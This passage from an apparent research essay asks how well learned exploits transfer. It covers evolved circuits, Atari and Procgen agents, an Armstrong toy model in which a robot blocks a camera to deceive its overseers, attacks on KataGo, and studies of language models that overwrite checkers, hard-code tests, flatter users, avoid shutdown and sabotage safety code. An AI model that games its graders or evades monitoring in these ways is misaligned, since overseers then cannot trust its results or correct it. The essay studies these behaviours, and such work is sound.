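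Varying the test cases doesn't always produce a general solution. Gordon and Bentley contrast the tone discriminator evolved on several chips with Miller and Thomson's attempt to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers. Miller and Thomson didn't get a general multiplier when they scored the circuits on only some of the 64 possible inputs, even when they drew a new random set of inputs in every generation. One likely reason is that each multiplication carries separate information, so getting some right doesn't make the others right. The tone discriminator, by contrast, could use one solution, the clock, on all the chips.

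These experiments therefore support most of the second view. Selection can exploit outside influences without a model, and variety or renewed selection can make the results less brittle. The experiments offer little support for the third view, but they don't contradict its theorem about agents that adapt to changed conditions. The tone discriminator's correct output for each tone is the same at every temperature and on every chip, so the circuit can succeed by being insensitive to those conditions and doesn't need to track them.

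### From circuits to programs

These circuits had unusually direct access to the physical world. Engineers normally follow rules that keep stray influences out of digital hardware. Gordon and Bentley explain that the gates in a chip are really amplifiers, and that designers allow each output enough time to settle at a clear high or low value before anything else uses it. The manufacturer then guarantees that the chip will behave like ideal logic within a certain range of conditions. Thompson deliberately dropped these rules in his 1996 experiment. Armstrong's room would run on a computer designed by these rules, so a signal from a nearby machine would be much less likely to affect the room.

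Bird and Layzell go further and argue that evolving a truly novel sensor in a simulation is practically impossible, because the experimenter has to specify in advance how the simulated world can affect the agent. That may be right for sensors of radio or vibration, but experimenters can also specify influences without realizing it. Gordon and Bentley mention that John Koza and colleagues evolved circuits in a simulator but couldn't build many of them, because the circuits relied on behaviour that the simulator allowed, such as extremely high currents. The overflow in Feldt's landing simulator also required no hardware fault.

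## Game-playing agents: replayed tricks, changed levels and attacks that transfer

A video game runs in software, so researchers can replay a situation exactly, or change one detail and keep everything else the same. Both are much harder with a physical circuit. Experiments on game-playing agents therefore give clearer evidence of how well a learned trick transfers to new situations, though most of them measure ordinary skill rather than exploits.

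### Replaying a winning sequence

The Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s, had no source of random numbers. Many AI researchers test their agents on its games through a platform called the Arcade Learning Environment, which originally had no randomness either. Each game began in the same state every time, and the same actions always led to the same result. An agent could get a high score by memorizing a good sequence of actions and ignoring the screen.

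*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that does almost exactly this. It stores its play histories as a tree, with the reward it received at each point. It then follows the best path it has found, occasionally taking a random action in case a better path branches off. Since nothing in the game is random, the Brute has to try an action only once at a given point to determine its immediate result. In an earlier comparison with a different test procedure, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

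The tree correctly predicts what will happen if the Brute repeats something it has done before, but contains no information about sequences it hasn't tried. This makes the tree about as pure as a memorized exploit can be. It exploits the game's lack of randomness.

Machado and colleagues removed this flaw with "sticky actions". At each step there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the agent's new choice. If a memorized sequence switches actions 20 times, the chance that every switch happens on time is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. The table shows average scores after 50 million frames of play for the Brute and for a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns from the screen how valuable each action is.

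| Game | Brute, no repeats | Brute, random repeats | DQN, no repeats | DQN, random repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's performance collapsed, while the DQN's barely changed. This isn't quite a test of transfer, because both agents also trained with the random repeats. The Brute failed because the same history rarely came up twice, so it could not settle on a good sequence of actions. A 2015 experiment by Hausknecht and Stone comes closer. They added randomness to the play of evolved networks that had memorized their games, and even a mild amount made the scores significantly worse. Networks that had evolved with some randomness scored lower in games without it but held up better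 in games with it.

Where the randomness is added also matters. Some researchers had the agent wait for a random number of steps at the start of each game, but methods like the Brute still do well because everything after the start remains predictable. In Freeway, the wait has no effect at all. Agents can also still trigger bugs that require a perfectly timed sequence of actions, such as the one in Q\*bert. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, turns sticky actions on by default, although they usually lower the scores of ordinary learning agents somewhat.

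### Changing the game after training

An agent that sees the whole screen can still rely on memorization and end up not far from how the Brute plays, despite what the DQN's scores might suggest. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple games in which a program can generate any number of different levels. In one experiment, model-free agents met the same levels in the same order in every training episode. In most games they became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be learning to play. When the levels came at random, their performance showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

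In the main experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on small sets did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones in almost every game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

That is far more than the 20 settings of the earlier toy example, which compared only two tricks. A large network has another option, which is to learn something specific about each of several hundred levels, and variety rules this out only when there are too many levels to remember. (Size isn't simply a handicap, though. Larger networks did better on new levels than smaller ones.)

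Procgen changes the whole level, but in *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) made specific changes to Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. They compared A3C, a standard model-free agent, with their own Schema Network. A Schema Network learns rules of cause and effect, such as that a ball touching a certain kind of brick brings a reward, and plans backward from the reward to the actions that would produce it. After training on the ordinary game, both agents played altered versions with no further training.

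| Change to the game | A3C | A3C with added object information | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Target that jumps to a new place when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network had scored 36.3 on the standard game, so moving the paddle didn't lower its score. It is harder to tell how much A3C's score fell, because Kansky and colleagues don't report its score on the standard game. A3C may never have played well, since it had trained for only 200,000 frames, while the DQN in the Atari comparison had trained for 50 million.

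Another test is fairer in this respect, because both agents trained until their scores levelled off. In training, bricks of some colours earned a point and bricks of others lost one, and their positions were random. The test put all the bricks that earned points on one side, so an agent that had learned what causes the reward should aim there. The Schema Network averaged 5.8 points, against 1.6 for the better version of A3C, but scores varied from game to game by more than this gap. There is good evidence that a causal model helps when the rules stay the same and the layout changes, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

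### Blocking the camera

Armstrong's *A toy model of the control problem* (2015) describes a small game with a real exploit. A robot moves around a 5 by 7 grid and pushes blocks towards a hole. The designers want exactly one block in the hole, but the robot can earn a reward for each block. A camera that looks along the bottom row is supposed to end the run once a block has gone in. If the robot first obstructs the camera's view with one block, it can push several others into the hole.

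As with the distant move in five-in-a-row, the robot could stumble on this without any concept of a camera. Gwern Branwen, a writer who built a version of the game, makes this point in *AI Risk Demos*. He argues that we don't need to ask whether an AI has bad "intent", because the simplest methods predictably produce such solutions.

Branwen trained a deep Q-network on the game. After about 3,000 actions it seemed to have learned to push a block into the hole, and by 30,000 it seemed to push a block into the bottom row first, which would be the first half of the trick. But Branwen found it hard to tell what the network was doing, and he doesn't report how often it went on to push in several blocks.

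There is also reason to doubt that the trick earned the robot more reward. A commenter under Armstrong's follow-up post, *Toy model of the AI control problem*, recalls trying to get a demo, apparently this one, to behave deceptively, and finding that the best move was to do exactly what the humans wanted. The starting layout supports this. The robot begins directly above a block that is in the same column as the hole, so it can deliver the block in three moves down. When the camera detects the delivery, the board resets and the robot can repeat it. Every other block takes longer, since the robot has to walk around it first. Blocking the camera helps only if the robot ignores rewards after a restart. If it counts them, blocking only slows it down, because delivering the block below it gives it a chance of a reward every three moves.

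Armstrong wrote that Branwen's demo didn't show everything he wanted it to, so he programmed a simpler version. It had so few arrangements of robot and blocks that a table could list the value of every action in each one. Once the program had fully updated the table, the robot took the most efficient plan from any starting position, including a deceptive plan when that was best.

The finished table contains numbers for actions and nothing about cameras, so an agent can carry out the trick without representing what a camera is. The table is weaker evidence that an agent can discover the trick without a model, because the program appears to have filled it in by working through the known rules of the game, which amounts to using a model. Branwen's run doesn't establish that trial and error found the whole trick.

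Neither Armstrong nor Branwen reports changing the layout after training. If somebody moved the camera to another wall, a robot using the same table would still park a block in the bottom row, where it would no longer hide anything. A commenter on the 2015 post proposed another test, in which the run ends as soon as anything obstructs the camera's view. A robot trained under the old rules would then end every run before earning a reward, at least until it learned something else.

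### Agents with a built-in model

Schema Networks received a list of the objects on the screen and played one family of games. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) made a broader comparison in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. They tested MuZero, the planning program from the earlier example of the protected chess king. MuZero's model predicts only the rewards, the values of positions and the actions that a good player would choose, not what the screen will look like. They compared it with a model-free agent that they built with the same kind of network and the same code, as far as possible.

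After training on 500 Procgen levels, the model-free agent scored 0.36 on new levels, on a scale from 0 to 1, and MuZero scored 0.50. A third agent, which learned to make MuZero's predictions but didn't plan with them, scored 0.45. So nearly two thirds of MuZero's gain over the model-free agent came from learning to predict, which presumably gave the network a better internal description of the game. Training MuZero to also predict its own future internal states raised its score to 0.64.

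Additional training of this kind made little difference with only 10 training levels, but a large difference with 100 or more. A model learned from a few levels may be accurate only for those levels. An agent needs varied training to learn a good model, so the two are not entirely separate alternatives.

New tasks were much harder than new levels. Anand and colleagues also trained the agents to control a simulated robot arm, then gave them tasks they hadn't practised, with the same arm and physics. After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of attempts at those tasks but only 26.5% of attempts at new ones. The model-free agent's rates were 85.2% and 6.8%. With 45 training tasks, MuZero's lead on new tasks was smaller, at 17.7% to the model-free agent's 10.8%. After these agents had some practice on the new tasks, they were about equal, at 76.7% for MuZero and 78.1% for the model-free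 agent.

One likely explanation is that MuZero's model mostly covers what mattered for the old rewards. When researchers tried to reconstruct the screen from the model's internal state in the game Chaser, the state contained precise information about the player's current position, but that information was lost five steps ahead. An agent with an adequate model must still find out what the new task rewards. A previously unknown exploit resembles a new task in both respects. The agent's old rewards may never have depended on the flaw, so its model may leave the flaw out, and the agent has no reason to look for it until it happens to get a reward from it.

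### Beating superhuman Go programs

The strongest evidence that a trick can transfer comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, an open-source Go program that far surpasses the best human players, learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations. Search length is measured in visits, and by one estimate 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

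Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, though even amateurs beat the attacker easily. It claimed one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. KataGo's network treated those stones as harmless, estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%, and passed. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules used for computer Go, KataGo got no points for areas containing the attacker's stones, so it lost.

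A simple rule against passing too early stopped the attack completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against KataGo with this rule. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the very last move. The attacker won all 1,048 games when the defended KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when it used 4,096 visits. Against KataGo without the rule, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

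Without further training, the second attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These percentages are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs, and this attacker loses to amateurs.

People have used the trick much more successfully. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then used the same method without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against an independently run version of KataGo and also beat Leela Zero. He beat KataGo even after giving it nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would beat almost anyone. Other players have since used the trick to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

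### How the retrained defenders fared

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its practice games to start from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 test games against a version using only 32 visits. But after more training against the new versions, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring, though in a slightly different way.

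Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether stronger defences would hold. By then KataGo had trained on ring positions for more than twice as long. A retrained attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. A different attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, using a new trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

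For a second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran a nine-round arms race. In each round, the defender trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved defender. The final defender reliably beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the arms race did provide some protection.

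All the attackers in the arms race captured rings, and their attacks differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. A human who knows how to defend against one can easily defend against the others, but the defenders seem to have learned responses to particular kinds of ring instead of a general rule. As in the six-step example, a small change defeated the stored response, though here the response was the defender's, not the attacker's.

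The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this might explain its trouble with large rings. Tseng's team trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original attacker, which had not been trained against this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, an attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits.

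The type of network is therefore not the cause. Self-play is a likelier one. All these programs probably trained that way, and a program that only plays copies of itself may never encounter an attack on a ring. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that altered pictures transferred between types of network but poorly between learning methods. A Go program trained by another method would be a better test. All these results date from 2024 or earlier, and current versions of KataGo may be harder to beat.

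### Whether the attacker had a model

The Go attack relied on a model of its opponent, which was a copy of KataGo's own network. During both training and play, the attacker searched ahead and used this copy whenever it needed KataGo's reply to a move. This is close to model-based exploitation.

The attacker's model of KataGo was fairly crude, though. It treated KataGo as a player that moves without searching. KataGo did search in most of the games, and the attacker still won them. Simulating KataGo's search more accurately brought no improvement in tests of up to 128 visits, and letting the attacker search beyond 600 visits didn't help either. The search also contained no explanation of why KataGo misjudges rings.

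Part of the exploit also works without the search. One of the attackers that Tseng's team trained won 13% of its games when it played directly from its network. That network might contain its own model, like the planning that researchers found inside a Sokoban agent, so even this result doesn't clearly show that an AI can exploit what it does not model.

Some much simpler Go programs can win without predicting anything. Wang's team wrote one that places stones at random near the edge of the board. Playing white, it won 45% of games against the strongest KataGo network without search. An earlier KataGo network, also without search, lost every game to a program that played entirely at random. But these programs stopped working well once KataGo searched with as few as four visits, and the researchers had based them on the behaviour of a trained attacker. The tricks that beat KataGo with search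 came from attackers that could predict its moves.

### A shared flaw, varied training or a model

For a fixed trick, the best predictor of transfer is whether the new target has the same flaw. An attack on the final KataGo network also worked well on a network from a quarter of the way through its training, but not on a much earlier one. The ring attacker won games only on boards of at least 12 by 12, where it could set up its ring. The Brute's sequences failed once the game stopped being predictable, and understanding the game would not have prevented this.

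But a shared flaw doesn't guarantee a high success rate. Leela Zero evidently has the flaw, because people have beaten it with the ring attack, yet the automated attacker won only 6.1% of games against it. The attacker's search kept predicting the moves KataGo would make, and Leela Zero played differently. A person who understands that the aim is to capture a ring can adjust to those differences. The comparison with the human expert isn't controlled, since he chose his own games and could learn between them, but it suggests that modeling the aim of the attack lets an attacker exploit the same flaw much more successfully.

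Variety in training predicts transfer only to cases that differ in the ways the training examples did. Agents trained on thousands of Procgen levels learned to handle new levels, while training on dozens of robot tasks did little to help with new tasks. KataGo's millions of practice games were varied by any ordinary measure, but hardly any of them contained the ring.

The automated attackers also trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, so they could lose as often as they needed to without the defender learning anything. Many real attackers would lack this advantage. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep updating while an attacker is still trying to learn an exploit. An attacker that learns only by trial and error would then have to relearn its trick each time the defender changed.

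## Language models: what carries over when a learned exploit meets a new task

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. The text includes programming manuals, bug reports and many stories about people who cheated in games and exams. Developers then reinforce particular behaviour, along with any exploits that their scoring rewards. The five-in-a-row network never had any information about computer memory, but a language model in the same tournament could probably explain, before playing a game, why a distant move would crash a carelessly written opponent.

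Language models therefore usually have some model of what they exploit. An experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives some idea of how general their knowledge of software is. Researchers took a language model with no special training in predicting software and trained it to predict how a command-line terminal responds to commands. Its score on terminals rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose by 5.0 to 11.8 points on three other kinds of software environment, which use different commands and give different kinds of response. These gains began within the first ten training steps, which is easier to explain if the model already had much of the relevant knowledge. Knowledge that predicts how software responds to actions is a world model, though a limited one.

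Language models can still learn exploits that their knowledge doesn't explain. Developers often use a second AI to judge answers, and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) mentions judges that accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. A model trained against such a judge can learn to produce these strings instead of solving the problem. This is probably a memorized exploit, because a model can't infer from general knowledge of computers that a particular judge accepts a curly bracket. The model also has to produce such a string during training before it can learn the exploit. In control runs where the researchers hadn't seeded such patterns, the models produced them so rarely that no exploitation began within 300 steps.

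### Technique, tendency and knowledge

Suppose training has rewarded a model for overwriting the program that checks its answers. On a new task, the model may use the same technique again. It may instead have acquired a tendency to look for any way to get the score that is easier than doing the task. It also has knowledge of how files, tests and graders work, which it could use to build a new exploit.

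The narrow view is mostly about techniques. A model's knowledge comes largely from pretraining, so the model may be able to build a new exploit even if nobody rewarded it for an old one. To show that exploitation training made a difference, researchers have to compare the model with one that has as much knowledge but no such training.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) comes close to such a comparison by testing two sibling models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. R1-Zero, whose later training relied on reinforcement learning, exploited flaws substantially more often than V3 on the same tasks. Both started from the same pretrained model, so the gap is more likely due to a difference in tendency than in knowledge. But reinforcement learning also makes models better at carrying out multi-step plans, which could make exploits easier for them.

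*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), makes the stronger claim that training on harmless shortcuts can teach a model to treat its evaluator as something separate from the task, a strategy the model can then use elsewhere. Such a model would represent what Armstrong wanted to keep out of his AI's goals. However, a model could also cheat on several tasks because it has learned a few related tricks, so examples of such cheating are not enough to support the claim.

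### From number puzzles to programming tasks

The most detailed test is in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave language models arithmetic puzzles in which the model had to combine numbers to reach a target, for example 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. Each puzzle came as two files, one for the solution and one with the program that checks it, and the model could edit both. It could therefore earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target or making the checker accept anything. The researchers also checked each answer against the original puzzle, so they could tell which had happened.

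Khalifa and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, and only two learned to cheat. The other six presumably knew how to edit a file, so that knowledge alone wasn't enough. The researchers then trained models to imitate 15,599 successful solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of these solutions, fewer than 200, happened to contain cheating. Several models that had not learned to cheat before now did so within 100 steps, and one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, eventually cheated on 96% of puzzles. When the researchers removed the cheating examples from the imitation data, this model's cheating rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning.

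The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always overwrote the checker, while a smaller model that had learned to cheat without any examples changed the target instead. Given the puzzle above, the smaller model found an expression equal to 175 and changed the target from 57 to 175.

Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. They showed the models up to three tests for each problem and hid the rest. Another AI looked for solutions that hard-coded the visible tests, for example by returning the expected answer for each listed input. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated this way rose from 4% to 41% for one model and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. For the third model, it was 3% after the imitation stage and 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder problems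 from LeetCode, the three models cheated in 10% to 14% of the solutions that passed.

Hard-coding answers is a different technique from overwriting a checker, and Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models generalized a disposition to exploit rewards. Calling the old technique irrelevant would be an overstatement, though.

The AI monitor checked only for hard-coding, so these rates don't measure how often the models also tried to overwrite the tests. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B returned 1 for every input and added a comment that it was overriding the implementation to make the test pass, which sounds a lot like its earlier behavior.

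If a model becomes worse at solving problems honestly, cheating makes up a larger share of its solutions even if the amount of cheating stays the same. But for this alone to explain a rise from 4% to 41%, the number of honest solutions would have had to fall by about 94%.

The best evidence for a tendency to cheat comes from a variation in which the researchers subtracted part of the reward whenever Qwen2.5-7B cheated on a puzzle. With the largest penalty, its rate of cheating on programming problems fell from 38% to 15% in HumanEval and from 14% to 3% in LeetCode. The penalized and unpenalized versions had the same pretraining and had imitated the same solutions, so rewarding one technique on puzzles made another more common on programming problems.

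### Cheating in unrelated tasks

Puzzles with two Python files are fairly similar to programming problems, so Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, provide a test of transfer between less similar tasks. They trained a model to get high scores from a flawed reward model while evading a detector. Training only on programming tasks where the model could game the tests raised its rate of sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming programming tests from 4.2% to 28.3%.

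Techniques for gaming a test don't help a model flatter a user, so these results point to a broader tendency. The model could already agree with people before this training, so the results don't show new knowledge. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because ordinary reinforcement learning against a reward model also made models more sycophantic in these experiments, and some of the increase may come from strong optimization in general. A model trained equally hard on programming tasks with a reward it couldn't game would be a useful comparison.

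Different kinds of cheating may look different inside a model. Beigi and colleagues measured how well a detector trained on one kind of cheating recognized another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors scored 0.75 to 0.77 between sycophancy and needlessly long answers, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when one of the two kinds was gaming programming tests. However, these detectors used the internal state of the reward model, and the model that cheats may represent its behaviour differently.

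*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) changed the cheating model's internal state. The researchers found directions in this state that could make the model cheat less on programming tasks. These directions also greatly reduced cheating on tasks written in ordinary language, after the researchers used 91 examples to adjust when to apply them. Pushing the model in the opposite direction made it less honest. These results fit the idea that different kinds of cheating share a tendency, but directions that affect honesty in general could also produce them.

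The ordinary-language tasks came from *School of Reward Hacks* by Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025). They collected more than a thousand examples of cheating on small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem that satisfies the grading criteria without being any good, and trained models to imitate them. The models then cheated in new settings. One of them, GPT-4.1, also behaved badly in unrelated ways, such as trying to avoid being shut down. The examples covered many techniques, which favours learning what the techniques have in common, just as training in 20 settings favoured the trick that worked in all of them. But nearly every example showed cheating, so we can learn little from the experiment about models that discover an exploit by accident.

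In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. They told a model about possible exploits, either in its instructions or through additional training documents, and then trained it on programming environments that Anthropic had used for its real models. The model learned to cheat. In later tests it also cooperated with malicious users, and in 12% of attempts it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research. Sabotage doesn't earn a higher score, so more carried over than a tendency to exploit rewards. Because the researchers had told the model about the original exploits, the study doesn't show that an AI can exploit what it doesn't model.

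Training can also make a model better at finding new exploits. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models to find loopholes in historical systems of rules and tested them on artificial and fictional ones. The best version found loopholes at a rate more than 15 percentage points higher than models trained directly on the artificial or fictional rules. A model can't have memorized loopholes in rules it has never seen, so the training probably made it better at applying general knowledge about how rules fail.

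### Security agents that did worse on unseen scenarios

Practice can also make a learned exploit narrower. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to find and exploit weaknesses in test machines. This was its assigned task, so its success isn't reward hacking, but the experiment measures how well learned exploits transfer. A program generated the practice scenarios, and the researchers tested the agent on unseen scenarios with the same kinds of weakness but different details.

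The study compared four rewards. One depended only on success, and the others added a bonus for taking fewer rounds, a bonus for lower running costs, or both. A round is one response from the model and the commands it issues. The table shows the percentage of unseen scenarios that the agent solved within 20 rounds.

| Reward | Selected version | After 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 88 | 83 |
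| Success and fewer rounds | 90 | 75 |
| Success and lower cost | 90 | 87 |
| Success, fewer rounds and lower cost | 87 | 79 |

Success on the training scenarios stayed high in all four cases. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so a fall of three or five points could easily be due to chance, but a fall of 15 points probably isn't. Normann and colleagues noticed that agents with the bonus for fewer rounds often tried familiar exploits before seeing any evidence that they would work. This saves time on familiar scenarios but wastes it on others. Although the agents had a language model's general knowledge of computers, training taught them to act before using it.

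In a separate final test, the best agent succeeded in all ten attempts at each of the ten scenarios with a familiar kind of weakness. On a kind that the researchers had left out of training, it succeeded in two of ten attempts. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, succeeded in all ten of its attempts on that kind without this training. Normann and colleagues suggest that success on this kind depends strongly on knowledge from pretraining. If so, the agent had techniques and a strong inclination to use them, but not enough knowledge to build the exploit it needed. The models' difference in size may also explain part of the gap.

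### Agents that go looking for the scorer

Suppose AI agents in a security evaluation broke into another company's systems, mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. An agent with this motive has to represent that a scorer exists outside its task and that someone else's systems may contain information about it. The break-in would therefore be good evidence that the agents reasoned from knowledge. A learned tendency could well contribute, because training that rewards high scores could make agents interested in whatever produces the scores. But the evidence for this tendency would be much weaker without a comparison group of agents with the same knowledge and different training.

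### A change of persona, or a familiar prompt?

A change in the model's persona might also explain some of these results. Researchers use "persona" for the default character of a language model that developers have trained to act as a helpful assistant. Rewarding the model for cheating may change this persona into one that cheats, lies and sabotages. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) favours an account of this kind, in which training affects general traits as well as responses to particular tasks.

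A change of persona would explain why MacDiarmid's model sabotaged research, which a tendency to look for loopholes would not. It could also explain the rise in sycophancy that Beigi and colleagues found. This explanation overlaps with the idea that a tendency carries over, since a persona that cheats has a tendency to cheat. But a dishonest persona doesn't supply the knowledge an exploit requires, such as how to overwrite a checker.

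*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides some evidence of such a change inside models. Researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating. Its rate of bad behaviour on the main test was still 0%, but a feature of its internal state that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" became more active. The shift may be present before it affects ordinary answers, or it may be too small to matter.

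A simpler explanation is that models cheat when a prompt resembles the ones they cheated on in training. This could well apply to the puzzle experiment, because when Khalifa and colleagues moved on to HumanEval, they kept the two files, much of the wording and the statement that only passing the test earns a reward. In another variation, they told the models during training that the checker had a loophole and how to use it. The models then cheated nearly all the time, but almost stopped when the researchers removed this hint. So a model can practise an exploit thousands of times and still rarely use it without a hint in the prompt.

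Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested both explanations by varying the system prompt, the instructions that come before every task. They trained a model by reinforcement learning on programming problems with a flawed grader, using a prompt that cast it as a programmer. The model then cheated on 49.8% of test problems under the same prompt and on 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating, so the wording of the prompt hardly mattered in this case. But the test problems and the flaw were of the same kind as in training, so the experiment shows that a technique survived a change of instructions and doesn't show a new exploit.

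In other experiments, how widely a learned behaviour spread depended heavily on the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models to imitate one of four behaviours, including reward hacking, under 15 prompts. The behaviour tended to spread more widely if the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to that of its default persona. The correlation between distance from the default and how narrow the behaviour stayed was 0.72 for one type of model and 0.59 for the other.

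The researchers also brought a prompt closer to the default without changing its words. Training under a "playful mentor" prompt normally made models cheat 18.5 percentage points more often under that prompt than under others. When the researchers first used ordinary web text to teach a model to respond to the playful prompt as it would with no system prompt, the same training in cheating produced no gap. The prompt's wording was the same in both cases, so similar wording can't explain the difference.

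Zhao and colleagues also managed to stop cheating from spreading. They trained a model $f_\theta$ to cheat under one prompt, and added a penalty for any change in how it responded under the default prompt $s_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot\mid s_0,x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot\mid s_0,x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training error, $f_0$ is the original model, $x$ is a task, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' responses differ. Without the penalty, one model cheated on 69.0% of problems under the training prompt and 69.5% under other prompts. With the penalty, the rates were 74.2% and 10.7%. The penalized model had learned the technique at least as well, and nothing suggests that it knew less about programming. How far the exploit spread to other prompts depended on what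 else the training changed.

This supports the persona explanation, but a default persona and a general tendency to cheat are hard to tell apart in these experiments. The penalty preserves everything the model does under the default prompt, including any reluctance to cheat that doesn't come from a persona.

### Separating a habit from fresh reasoning

An experiment that separates habit from fresh reasoning has to vary what a model knows while keeping its training in exploitation the same. Jose and Stastny (2026) come closest to this in *Shallow Beliefs*. Before reinforcement learning, they trained some copies of a language model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described exploits and presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. All copies then practised on the same 103 programming problems, whose tests were wrong, so a model could usually pass only by cheating.

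The copies that had read the documents learned to cheat sooner, typically within 10 to 15 steps. All the copies that learned to cheat, with or without the documents, ended up cheating nearly all the time. Although the documents had made the models speak well of reward hacking, the models that had read them behaved worse afterwards on tests of blackmail, deception and similar behaviour. Their scores in separate training runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the others, where higher is worse. Part of this gap existed before reinforcement learning. By contrast, models told during training that cheating was acceptable learned to cheat but scored about as well as models that never learned to cheat. So a model can learn a technique without its wider behaviour changing.

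This isn't quite the experiment we need. The documents changed the models' attitudes along with their knowledge, and the other models' instructions also included hints about the exploits. Jose and Stastny measured bad behaviour in general rather than whether the models could exploit a new flaw.

A cleaner version could use an invented software library with an unusual flaw. All the models would read documents about the library, but only half of the models would get documents that mention the flaw. Half of the models in each group would then train on puzzles that reward overwriting the checker, and the other half on the same puzzles with a secure checker. All the models would then get a new task whose grader uses the library. The table gives made-up rates at which the models might exploit the flaw if one explanation were entirely right.

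| Rewarded for cheating | Read about the flaw | Habit of trying things | Reasoning from knowledge | Tendency that uses knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No | Yes | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Yes | No | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If knowledge and training work separately, reading about the flaw makes the same difference in both training groups. If the trained tendency works by putting knowledge to use, reading makes a larger difference to models that were rewarded for cheating. The size of this effect is

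$$I=(r_{\text{both}}-r_{\text{training}})-(r_{\text{reading}}-r_{\text{neither}})$$

where each $r$ is the rate at which one group exploits the flaw. In the table, $I$ is 20 percentage points in the last column and zero in the two before it.

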